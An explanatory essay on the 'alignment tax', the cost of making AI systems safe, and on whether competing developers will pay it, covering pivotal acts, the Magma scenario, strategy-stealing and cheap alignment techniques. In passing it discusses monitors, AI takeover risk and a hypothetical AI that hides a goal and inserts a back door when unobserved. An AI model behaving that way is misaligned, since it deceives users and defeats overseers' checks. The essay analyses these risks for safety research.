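# The Assumption That Every Frontier AI Developer Will Pay the Alignment Tax

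## What the alignment tax is and what plans assume about it

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost of building and running an AI system that does what its developers intend, compared with an equally capable system built without that care. Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center, gave the usual definition of alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan 2021). He said an aligned system is trying to do what you want it to do.

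Most proposals for keeping advanced AI safe include a step that costs the developer time or money, such as running months of extra tests, paying for a second AI system to check the work of the first, or holding back a finished model. These proposals assume the developer will accept that cost, but the developers are mostly companies that sell competing products. If a developer refuses, the public can't easily solve the problem by avoiding AI systems it distrusts. Christiano told Filan that if handing work to AI systems is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who distrust those systems have no comparable alternative, and opting out together may be a very hard coordination problem.

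The Alignment Forum's reference entry on the alignment tax, by markovial and Dakara, explains the term through two hypothetical extremes. With "No Tax", a developer loses nothing by aligning its system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. Dakara and markovial expect the truth to lie somewhere between. They also warn that "tax" misleads if it suggests only money, since lost performance and developers' time count too.

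The size of the alignment tax is hard to determine, even in hindsight. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a precaution against a failure that happens one time in a hundred. A developer that skips the precaution and has no accident has not learned that the precaution was a waste. Much of the disagreement about who will pay the tax is disagreement about its size, which nobody knows.

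### From added development time to a tax

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one that cuts every possible corner and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. He held that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

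His evidence was mostly analogy. Space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, need far more checking than machines on the ground, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code at what he says is a hundred times the normal cost per line. These examples don't measure anything about AI, but they do set a reasonable prior for novel software that has to work the first time. Yudkowsky thought even his own figure was optimistic. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* quotes a dialogue in which one of his characters gives the same 50% or two years and then calls it "a very, very optimistic lower bound".

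Christiano broadened the claim about delay to cover other sacrifices. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to his talk "Current work in AI alignment", given at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2019, and records that he attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk he described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent. The tax is the competence a person gives up to get an AI that robustly tries to do what they want.

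The talk's lasting contribution was to divide the work into two approaches, as markovial and Dakara summarise it. The first is to find the will to pay the tax, so that companies and governments accept it and don't deploy a system until it is aligned. The second is to reduce the tax. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or they can find aligned versions of the algorithms developers want to use anyway, with a tax low enough that developers will accept it. Persuasion, law and treaties belong to the first approach, and most technical research belongs to the second. Progress on either makes the other less demanding, because people need less willpower to pay a smaller tax, and those more determined to pay can accept clumsier methods.

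### Leike's three taxes

"Cost" covers several things that hurt a developer in different ways. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, posted around the start of 2023.

A performance tax is a loss of quality compared with the unaligned baseline. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computation that the aligned system needs to get back to the baseline's level. Suppose an aligned system matches its unaligned rival only if it spends 10% more computation on each answer. Its performance tax is 10%, and the developer pays it on every answer for as long as the product runs. A system that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one carries a tax of 100%. (A system that needs four attempts on one task in ten comes to 30% by the same convention. Leike's post has 40%, which also counts the first attempt as extra.)

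A development tax is the researchers' time, training computation and payment for human feedback that go into aligning a system before anyone uses it. A company that moves fifty engineers from product work to alignment incurs this tax. Leike observed that most of this effort doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the same fifty engineers are a smaller share of the total effort on a large project than on a small one.

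A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model's release. If a company finishes training a model in March and its alignment work takes until June, it loses three months of revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned version. Leike credits the researcher Richard Ngo with framing this tax, which is the closest of the three to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2017. Practice shortens the delay because a team can reuse its data and code, but Leike warned against extrapolating from that. Methods that rely on human judges stop working once models do tasks that humans struggle to evaluate, and developing new methods adds to the delay.

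Which of the three matters most depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already distinguished between AI systems' ability to compete on performance, on cost and on date, and applied the distinction to some invented futures. In one, a single system improves itself so fast that whoever builds it first gains control of events. A project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another, billions of AI systems gradually take over the economy across several decades. A delay of 100 days is then almost irrelevant, but a small permanent handicap in price or quality could decide which designs survive. Kokotajlo offered these as illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why the size of the tax has no single answer, since the same technique could be a minor handicap in one future and a decisive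 one in the other.

### Safety bought and usefulness given up

A developer that accepts some tax still has to decide how much. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by Buck Shlegeris, describes this choice as giving up some usefulness in exchange for some safety. The most usefulness the developer is willing to give up is its safety budget.

The trade-off between usefulness and safety can be drawn as a curve. The horizontal axis shows how much usefulness the developer sacrifices, for example as the percentage by which safety measures slow its work. The vertical axis shows how much safety it gets in return. The curve marks the most safety that known techniques can deliver for each sacrifice, and it flattens because a sensible developer first adopts the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. A better technique raises the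 curve. For example, a developer that will accept at most a 5% slowdown might get a monitor that catches eight harmful actions in ten instead of five. A developer that becomes willing to accept a 20% slowdown moves along the existing curve, adding measures it had ruled out because they would have slowed its work too much. The far end of the curve represents the sacrifices that Shlegeris considers largest, which are refusing to train or deploy a model whose risks the developer can't reduce.

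This is Christiano's division applied to a single company. Better techniques reduce the tax for a given level of safety, and a larger budget means more willingness to pay. Shlegeris notes that a developer in a stronger position can be more cautious, so research that makes its AI more capable may also enlarge its safety budget. He thinks this effect is weaker than it looks because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversation and hacking. The model also assumes that the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the resources spent, which is false of a company that adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy regulators, its staff or the public.

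### Four claims inside one assumption

Plans that rely on costly safety measures usually assume, without saying so, that developers will pay for them. That assumption bundles together four claims:

1. The leading developer is willing to pay.
2. It has time to pay before others catch up.
3. Every other developer able to build a dangerous system pays as well.
4. Payment continues with each new model.

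Any of these can be false while the rest are true. Shlegeris's two main reasons for using the trade-off model illustrate this for the leader. A developer with what he calls limited political will puts far less weight on the risk than the people urging caution do, so it lacks the willingness however long its lead is. His "rushed reasonable developer" shares all of their concerns and is willing, but it lacks the time because, for instance, a competitor is one year behind and it believes that it would be disastrous for that competitor to overtake it.

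Commercial competition mostly weakens developers' willingness to accept the tax. Leike imagines several companies with equally capable models, one of which accepts a performance tax. Customers who care about the affected ability move to a rival, and because switching is easy, he thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. So a tax far below markovial and Dakara's maximum could still rule out alignment for a company in a crowded market. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion and was less widely adopted. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways, and it is weak evidence for a general rule. He adds that even a company with no competitors would have reasons to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and every day of delay costs revenue.

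The damage from competition depends on how the developer spreads the cost. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the standard objection, that a rival who pays nothing will undercut any company that pays a lot, assumes a tax on every action. If fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk, a developer could reserve its expensive, specialised systems for those tasks. Making 1% of equally sized tasks ten times as expensive raises the total bill by 9%. This approach depends on whether anyone can identify the risky tasks in advance.

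Fast followers, developers that reach a capability soon after the leader and more cheaply because the leader went first, threaten the claim about time. Yudkowsky estimates that a project that takes two years when done carelessly would take three when done carefully, so a careful leader needs a head start of more than a year to finish ahead of a careless follower. If the follower is only six months behind, it finishes first. Followers also put pressure on willingness to pay the tax, since a company that expects to lose its lead anyway gains less from protecting it.

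Open-weight releases threaten the claim that everyone else will pay the alignment tax. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and modify it, including by undoing the alignment work. The number of parties who have to pay then grows from a handful of companies to more than anyone can list. Stable Diffusion was released this way, so its makers could not have imposed stricter safeguards on existing copies later. Competition and fast followers weaken the same claim more slowly, by adding companies at or near the frontier. *Alignment is not all you need* describes two possible results: developers may fail to put a solution to the alignment problem properly into practice, and responsible developers who slow down may hand the advantage to careless ones.

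This claim may not need to cover developers behind the frontier. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, suggests that the standards a world-leading system must meet may differ from the minimum that everyone must meet, and that the danger depends partly on how far ahead the leading system is. On that view, a small developer's carelessly built model may be tolerable if much stronger, aligned systems are at work, but it would not be if it were itself at the frontier.

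The claim that developers will keep paying the tax depends on how the required investment in safety grows with capability. Owen Cotton-Barratt writes *C* for the total investment in a technology's capability and *S* for the investment needed to keep it safe at that level. The tax is the ratio *S*/*C*. Some problems are "once-and-done", meaning that *S* levels off once engineers find a solution, while *C* keeps growing. If *S* stops at 10 units, the tax is 10% when *C* is 100 and 1% when *C* is 1,000. Other problems are ongoing, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new lines of attack and *S* keeps growing. He expects most technologies to mix the two, with the tax rising to a peak and then settling at a long-run level. He cares most about the height of the peak. If safety never requires more than 0.1% of the investment in capability, coordination should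 be fairly easy, but if it requires a thousand times the investment in capability, coordination will have to be very serious.

He also guesses that the alignment tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or somewhat beyond human ability. If he is right, a developer's readiness to pay the tax today is weak evidence of what it will do at the peak. Competition could also erode a lasting tax, because a company can accept a high tax for one year as an emergency and still cut a permanent one once rivals have had time to do without it.

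Leike's arithmetic for alignment bootstrapping, in which AI systems do the research to align their more capable successors, has the same weak point. Performance taxes matter less for AI systems doing this research because they aren't competing for customers. If the research for each generation would equal 1% of that generation's development cost without any tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%, which a developer might well accept. But this works only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. Otherwise the taxes compound, and a developer that has paid for several generations eventually can't afford the next.

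People who doubt that every developer will pay the alignment tax have proposed four responses. The first is to rely on a single careful developer with a large enough lead to pay the tax on behalf of the rest. The second is to make the tax so small that no developer has a reason to avoid it. The third is to use agreements and laws to oblige every developer to pay. The fourth, and least hopeful, is to expect that some developers will spend very little on safety and look for measures that would still help.

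## The case for one careful leader

The hardest of the four claims to defend is that every developer able to build a dangerous system will pay the alignment tax. Some people think one careful leader would be enough. They expect one company to reach powerful AI before the rest. If that company takes the danger seriously, they argue, it can stop racing, spend the months of its lead on alignment, and then use its aligned system to make the world safe before anyone else catches up. It would then hardly matter whether its rivals would have paid the tax.

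This view is attractive because it requires little cooperation. Persuading the board of one company is easier than persuading ten companies and several governments, and a company that is a year ahead can spend eleven months on safety and still be in front. But supporters disagree about what the leader should do with its aligned system, with proposals ranging from disabling every other AI project in the world to selling good products and setting an example.

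### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's version demands the most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with its AI, five others will be able to as well. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups gain the ability. Even if all the big developers hold back together, they only delay this. He argues that building a safe but weak system doesn't help either, comparing it to a sponge, which is very safe but won't stop a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

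He concludes that the leader must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. He thinks people can't respectably propose any known pivotal act, so he chose one that he can disown and that slightly overstates the power required.

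The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, defines "pivotal act" narrowly so that researchers can't apply it to any project with some remote benefit. One of its examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would get more than 800 years of thinking time per calendar month, which would make even a short lead effectively much longer, though they would still have to solve the alignment problem.

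But an AI strong enough to stop everyone else is also strong enough to kill everyone if its developers have aligned it badly. Yudkowsky argues that no "weak" pivotal act exists, because if an AI too weak to be dangerous could do the job, people could probably do it already. The leader therefore has to pay the alignment tax on a dangerously capable system, on the first serious attempt, with rivals months behind. He doesn't think anyone is on course to manage this. In a discussion on MIRI's site, he wrote that a handful of coordinated projects could not prevent someone else from building AGI three months to two years later.

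He has since moved further from the idea of a careful leader. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They would prefer a worldwide halt long enough for people to find ways to make themselves smarter.

### Magma

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, worked out a version with no single decisive act. He imagines a company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that realises it could build transformative AI within a year by training a model on many kinds of task with human feedback. Magma expects to have between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky calls this approach "nearcasting", which means asking what people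 should do if the decisive period came soon and developers used roughly their current methods.

Magma might cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, which is the action risk. It might also wait while someone less careful deploys one, which is the inaction risk. Each extra month of testing reduces the action risk and increases the inaction risk, so the length of Magma's lead largely determines how careful it can be.

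Karnofsky calls his advice a playbook because he thinks partial success at any piece would help, even if other pieces fail. The pieces are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. In his optimistic story, the careful company uses a lead of several months to run huge numbers of AI systems on alignment research and on showing others the danger. Careful developers then join forces until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them. A small lead could compound, since each advance helps produce the next.

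In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris listed things that Magma's systems might do to constrain other developers. They could repair the security holes in everyone's browsers and operating systems, help design technology for enforcing agreements on AI development, and detect dangerous projects elsewhere. They could also compete for easy paid work. If aligned systems have already driven down the price of proofreading, an unaligned one will have more trouble earning enough to buy computers for copies of itself. These measures don't destroy a rival's project, but they mean an unaligned system has to be more capable before it becomes dangerous.

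Magma's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe is a matter of judgement. Two analysts who agreed on the set-up and worked through the scenario in detail put it at 25% and 56%. Even the higher estimate leaves a 44% chance of catastrophe.

### Automated researchers and a place at the frontier

OpenAI adopted a related strategy in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but people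 close to the team later said the company didn't keep that pledge.

This is alignment bootstrapping as a company's strategy. It is appealing because people only need to directly align a system about as capable as themselves, whose work they have some hope of checking. But the strategy deals much more with how OpenAI would pay the alignment tax than with what would happen to developers who didn't. OpenAI promised to share its results, though a careless rival could ignore them.

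Anthropic makes a more modest claim. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, quotes the company calling its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". Karnofsky's playbook suggests how such a company could do good without being far ahead. Its revenue pays for safety research, other companies copy practices they have seen work, and its staff gain experience and credibility that they can take into government or to other developers. Frazier also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants government rules that bind everyone where voluntary action falls short.

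### What each version needs

All four versions depend, to very different degrees, on having a lead, protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, being willing to stop, and having some way to constrain other developers. Their proponents state some of the requirements below, and the others follow from what they propose.

| Version | Lead | Security of weights | Willingness to stop | How it constrains others |
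|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Long enough to align a dangerous system before rivals build theirs | Near-total until the act is over | The developer runs nothing dangerous until it has aligned it | The act itself |
| Magma | Six months to two years | Good enough that theft takes months | The company delays deployment, perhaps indefinitely | Cyber defence, monitoring, evidence of danger, help with standards |
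| Superalignment | Long enough for automated researchers to finish | Good enough to protect the automated researcher | The company holds back stronger models until the research catches up | Shared results, if others use them |
| Anthropic's bet | A place at the frontier, with a real lead needed only for a long pause | Good enough that careless rivals can't take its models | The company withholds a model that rivals would sell | Example, published research and support for binding rules |

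If a rival steals the leader's model on the day it is finished, the lead is gone, however willing the leader was to use it for safety work. Karnofsky thinks imperfect security still helps, because a theft that takes months leaves the leader most of its time. The thief may also need the software and working methods around the model to make full use of it.

### Copying the strategies of unaligned systems

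The leader wouldn't need a pivotal act if aligned systems could compete with unaligned ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) explains that this would require that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources, such as money or computing power, that their owner can later use for whatever turns out to matter.

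Suppose people with aligned systems own 90% of the world's computing power and unaligned systems own the other 10%. If the unaligned systems invest in chip factories, the aligned ones can too, and the shares stay roughly the same. The careful leader then has a much easier job than the one Yudkowsky assigns it. It has to ensure that aligned systems start with most of the resources, and the world can survive some developers who make no effort to align their systems.

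Aligned systems that start with most of the resources can keep most of them despite a modest alignment tax. If they start with 90% and their resources grow by 90% a year while those of unaligned systems double, their share falls to about 84% after ten years. A larger tax or a smaller starting share would be much more serious.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption holds automatically. He worries about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers know how to align AI, many people may not try to, and whatever values their systems end up with will gain influence. He also accepts that unaligned systems may get a one-time advantage if they care more about the long term than people do, because people spend resources now that an AI might save. He thinks this advantage would leave the basic contest unchanged.

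The researcher Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, was more worried and thought that even a one-time advantage could lose humanity much of the future's potential value. His deeper objection was that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and may fail to copy a subtle strategy that the user can't understand. Christiano answered that the user could want the AI to gather flexible influence while leaving the user in control, and that the AI would be well informed about which resources were worth having. Dai suspected that Christiano was interpreting the user's wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI is safe and broadly when arguing that it can compete. They didn't settle this, which leaves a gap in the case.

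Dai also pointed out that if the assumption is false or too hard to make true, it makes more sense to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get governments to coordinate. The case for a pivotal act is strongest where strategy-stealing fails, as it plausibly does in a conflict where attack is easier than defence. If an unaligned AI releases a lethal virus, people gain nothing by doing the same, because a virus can kill them but not the AI. Karnofsky accepts that such an imbalance could bring catastrophe even if aligned systems greatly outnumber unaligned ones, but he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome.

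### Stopping the others

Aligning one company's model does not align anyone else's. Defenders of the careful leader reply that its systems will be good enough at defence, research and persuasion to contain the rest, but many of the measures they have in mind need a government. A company can fix software and publish evidence of danger, but it has no authority to inspect a competitor's data centre. Karnofsky expects the state to do the enforcing. He thinks the United States could impose standards abroad through sanctions, threats or cyberattacks, without waiting for a treaty. If so, the leader supplies the evidence and the monitoring tools, and other developers pay the alignment tax because the state makes them.

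A pivotal act would avoid that dependence, but it would mean a private organisation imposing its will on the whole world. If rivals learned of the plan, they would have good reason to hurry, steal the system or attack first. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes that people who want to change the world's course look for many acts by many people and institutions. This takes more coordination, but the post argues that it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking. Christiano also considers the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He expects aligned systems to shorten the dangerous period gradually, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI could exploit to grow.

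### Joining the race

A careful company that enters the race adds money, talent and competition to it. Karnofsky's reply is that a company can keep its effect small by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already have, and can still make good profits. He adds that most people building AI don't share his worries, so they would carry on if the careful ones stayed away. (He discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and holds equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

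This reply works better for Anthropic's bet than for Magma's plan. A company that only keeps level with its rivals has no lead to use up, and one that wants a lead of several months has to push capabilities beyond theirs, at least in private. Secrecy limits the effect on the race only while it lasts. Anthropic's bet also depends on the word "regardless" in its statement. If powerful AI is coming at much the same speed whatever Anthropic does, joining the race does little harm. If each strong competitor makes the others hurry, the bet leaves less time for alignment.

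### Whose lead it is

A lead doesn't help if the developer that has it won't use it to work on alignment. Karnofsky concedes that outsiders find it hard to judge a company's leadership reliably. Until AI is dangerous, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to have influence later. A company that sincerely follows this argument behaves just like one that never meant to stop. He still thinks that reputations are somewhat informative, and that people can choose sensibly which company to help.

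Even a well-intentioned developer might rush to release an unfinished system if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that a competitor was weeks from deployment. Ryan Greenblatt's Plan C is for a leading company that is willing to use up its lead on safety work but has little help from government. Whether real leads are long enough for such plans is a separate empirical question.

Even the most careful developer may not produce the most aligned system. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance of success while a less careful rival has 4%. The careful developer tests its finished system, and the results usually lower its estimate of its own chance below 4%. It should then prefer to let the rival try. The developers could solve this by agreeing to deploy whichever system is best aligned, whoever built it, but that requires the cooperation that having a careful leader was supposed to make unnecessary.

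Shlegeris later regretted presenting his own version so calmly. In the 2023 talk he proposed that a company in Magma's position use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and test its models in staged situations where they seemed to have a chance to do something catastrophic. When he published the transcript, he added a warning that following such a plan in the next ten years would carry something like a 10–20% chance of AI takeover, and that it was totally unacceptable for companies to impose this on the world. He thought the plan made sense only for developers "already in exceptionally dire circumstances" after a massive failure of coordination. He would much rather they automate research over a decade than in a year, and thought that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for a total risk of about 1%. He kept working on the plan anyway because he still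 thought developers would likely do something riskier.

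## The case for making aligned systems as cheap as unaligned ones

A careful leading developer has to give up part of its advantage and then find a way to constrain everyone else. Neither would be necessary if aligned systems were as cheap and as capable as unaligned ones. Even a developer that thought the danger was nonsense would choose the aligned system, because it would be at least as good a product.

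This approach works even if nobody knows which company will lead and developers disagree about the size of the risk. It also covers developers that nobody has heard of yet. Its supporters therefore want researchers to shrink the alignment tax until developers would build aligned systems out of self-interest.

### Christiano's requirement

In *Scalable AI control*, an early Arbital article that used "control" to mean roughly what people now call alignment, Christiano set out to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can pursue other values. He saw no such gap at the time, but thought one might open if developers became especially good at building systems that pursue simple, explicit goals, since human values may not fit that form.

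In 2017 he turned this into a requirement for alignment research that aligned systems be competitive. Ideally, an aligned system would be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. Aligning it shouldn't take much more data or computation, or rule out the training techniques that work best. Without this requirement the problem is trivial, since anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead.

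Christiano gave two reasons for such a strict standard. First, people can easily tell when a method isn't competitive, but they struggle to tell by how much. If a method rules out a training technique that every rival uses, it clearly adds overhead, but nobody knows in advance whether that overhead is 5% or 500%, and people are tempted to guess low. Second, a developer can't safely use an uncompetitive method alone. Whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, and a country that handicaps its own AI industry may lose its position to a less prudent one. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency, and he wanted researchers to minimize it.

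In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal on competitiveness as well as alignment. He separated the cost of training a system from how well the finished system performs. A system that is cheap to train can still be uncompetitive if it needs a person's approval at every step.

The standard may be stricter than it needs to be. Researchers could spend years looking for a method with almost no overhead when a clumsier one would have prevented disaster. Christiano replied that failing to find such a method would also be informative, because convincing evidence that none exists would help persuade developers to coordinate. But that evidence is hard to produce. Showing that one design is hard to align doesn't show that every aligned system will be uncompetitive, and a sceptical developer can always assume that someone will find a better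 method.

### How the overhead grows

Christiano saw no reason to assume that aligning a system adds about 100% to the work rather than 1%. He cared more about how the extra cost grows as systems become more expensive. Suppose a developer builds a small system that costs 10 units and later a large one that costs 1,000. The table gives the cost of aligning each under three assumptions.

| How the overhead grows | System costing 10 units | System costing 1,000 units |
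|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 unit | 1 unit, a tax of 10% | 1 unit, a tax of 0.1% |
| In proportion to the system's cost | 2 units, a tax of 20% | 200 units, a tax of 20% |
| With the square root of the system's cost | 3.2 units, a tax of 32% | 31.6 units, a tax of 3.2% |

With a fixed overhead, the tax starts at the level that Leike thought might drive customers away and ends up too small for most of them to notice. With a proportional overhead, the developer of the large system spends 200 units on alignment, enough to build twenty of the small ones, and a rival that skips alignment saves all of it. The square-root case starts with the highest tax, but it falls to 3.2%. A single measurement on today's models therefore gives little evidence about which case applies.

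Christiano counts a method as successful if its overhead grows more slowly than the cost of the system, so that the share of resources going to alignment approaches zero. The fixed and square-root cases both pass this test. He guessed that the real overhead would also grow more slowly than the system's cost, but he thought proportional growth was plausible too. He admitted that some of the obstacles to his own approach could turn into a tight theoretical argument for proportional growth.

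Overhead probably grows differently for different safety measures. A developer writes the software for training on human feedback once and can reuse it on a larger model. A second AI system that checks every answer costs more as the number of answers rises. Human approval can add a larger percentage delay as AI agents get faster. If an agent takes ten minutes over each step and a person takes two minutes to approve it, approval adds 20% to the time. If the agent needs only one minute per step, the same approval adds 200%.

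Methods for aligning individual systems with little overhead might not be enough either. Even if researchers had such methods for projects A and B, a third developer could combine parts of both into a more efficient system that neither method covers.

With practice, developers can make some alignment techniques more efficient. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's behaviour in staged ethical dilemmas. Some training examples resembled the test and put the AI itself in a dilemma. In others, a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice consistent with Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants its model to have. About three million tokens (short pieces of text) of this advice produced the same improvement as 28 times as much data from the first kind of example. The model trained on the advice also did better on an older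 version of the company's broader alignment assessment. Anthropic expects the advice to generalise better because it is less like the test. These results are the company's own measurements of how the model behaves.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some people think the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that an alignment technique makes a system more useful, so developers adopt it for their own benefit. In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, compares this with solar power. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, and in many places buyers choose them because they are cheaper than fossil fuels. Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, moved to fully renewable electricity in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and more stable costs.

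The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models less harmful. AE Studio points out that virtually all the leading developers now use it, whether or not they care about alignment, because a model without it can't compete. Evidence from OpenAI supports this. Leike reported in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

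AE Studio also lists ten research papers as examples. One introduced Shepherd, a fairly small model that researchers at Meta trained to find errors in other models' answers and suggest corrections. According to AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, human judges and GPT-4 preferred Shepherd's criticism to that of much larger models. A developer could use a critic like this to improve its product and to catch bad behaviour. Supporters of a negative tax also cite OpenAI's o1 model, which resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards much better than its predecessor. They say OpenAI rewarded each step of the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's public documentation at the time didn't confirm this.

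A similar idea is the "alignment windfall", an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI and also to improve its profits over the next 3–12 months. An investment with the same benefit for alignment that reduces profits over that period is a tax. The staff of Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, offer their own product as an example of a windfall. Elicit breaks a research task into small steps that people can check, instead of giving the whole task to one large model. Its customers' reputations depend on the answers, so they pay for a process they can inspect. Companies that sell tools for examining how a model works internally have a similar incentive to make those tools accurate.

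A company can only choose windfalls it knows about. Start-ups tend to look a few months ahead, and a company that finds a profitable technique has a reason to keep it secret. Outside researchers can therefore help by finding windfalls and publicising them. Public opinion can also create windfalls, as Volvo showed when it built its brand on car safety.

### What customers can see

RLHF is weaker evidence than it looks, because it combines two kinds of training. Teaching a model to answer questions makes it more useful, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests makes it less useful to some customers. Together they can be a gain even if the safety training alone is a loss. Leike noted that OpenAI's comparison left out content restrictions, which may have their own alignment tax. Still, some safety training is clearly commercially worthwhile. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of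 GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress, which would have been a serious liability in a commercial product.

Even if one technique has a negative tax, alignment as a whole may still have a large one. Suppose feedback training makes every model more useful, but making a very capable model safe also requires a year of extra research. Every developer will adopt the training, and the careless ones will skip the research. The training may even help them reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which is a wider worry about alignment techniques that make models more useful. AE Studio agrees that the techniques on its list are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

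The market rewards some kinds of safety. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not behaving unpredictably or making up facts. Fortune later reported that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win large corporate customers. But the same policy can attract one customer and lose another. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* describes companies in regulated industries choosing Anthropic's models, and also a dispute over government contracts after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on military use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings reassure engineers, investors and corporate buyers but may put off the wider public. Amodei has acknowledged that it is difficult to balance safety against commercial pressure (Fortune, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, 2026).

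A more serious problem is that customers can only pay for good behaviour they can see. Suppose two AI systems write equally good code in every test, but one has a hidden goal and will insert a back door once it is confident that nobody is checking. Customers will pay the same for both. The developer would have to spend money to find and remove the hidden goal, and would earn nothing from doing so until the system acted on it. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that precautions look worthwhile after a failure, but beforehand a developer is more likely to worry about a faster rival.

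Commercial pressure could even make hidden goals harder to find. RLHF trains a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, so it can hide a problem without fixing it. Outside pressure has a similar weakness when a company adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy other people. In the Redwood Research post on safety and usefulness, Shlegeris therefore favours techniques that work even if the company isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed, and whose results outsiders can check.

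### When the cheap technique stops working

OpenAI took about nine months to put GPT-3 through its first full round of alignment training, and later needed only about three. Leike warned that speeding up this training further won't shorten the delay for future models that need different methods. A developer that adopted a technique because it was profitable has no particular reason to notice when the technique stops making the system safe, as long as it still improves the product.

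At some level of capability, there may be no safe version of a system. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* raises the general worry that for almost any goal, and almost any system that achieves it safely, some other system achieves more of it unsafely. One commenter thought the hardest part was a threshold, perhaps not far above an average person's ability, beyond which more and more systems become dangerous. Past it, lowering the alignment tax of known techniques might not help at all.

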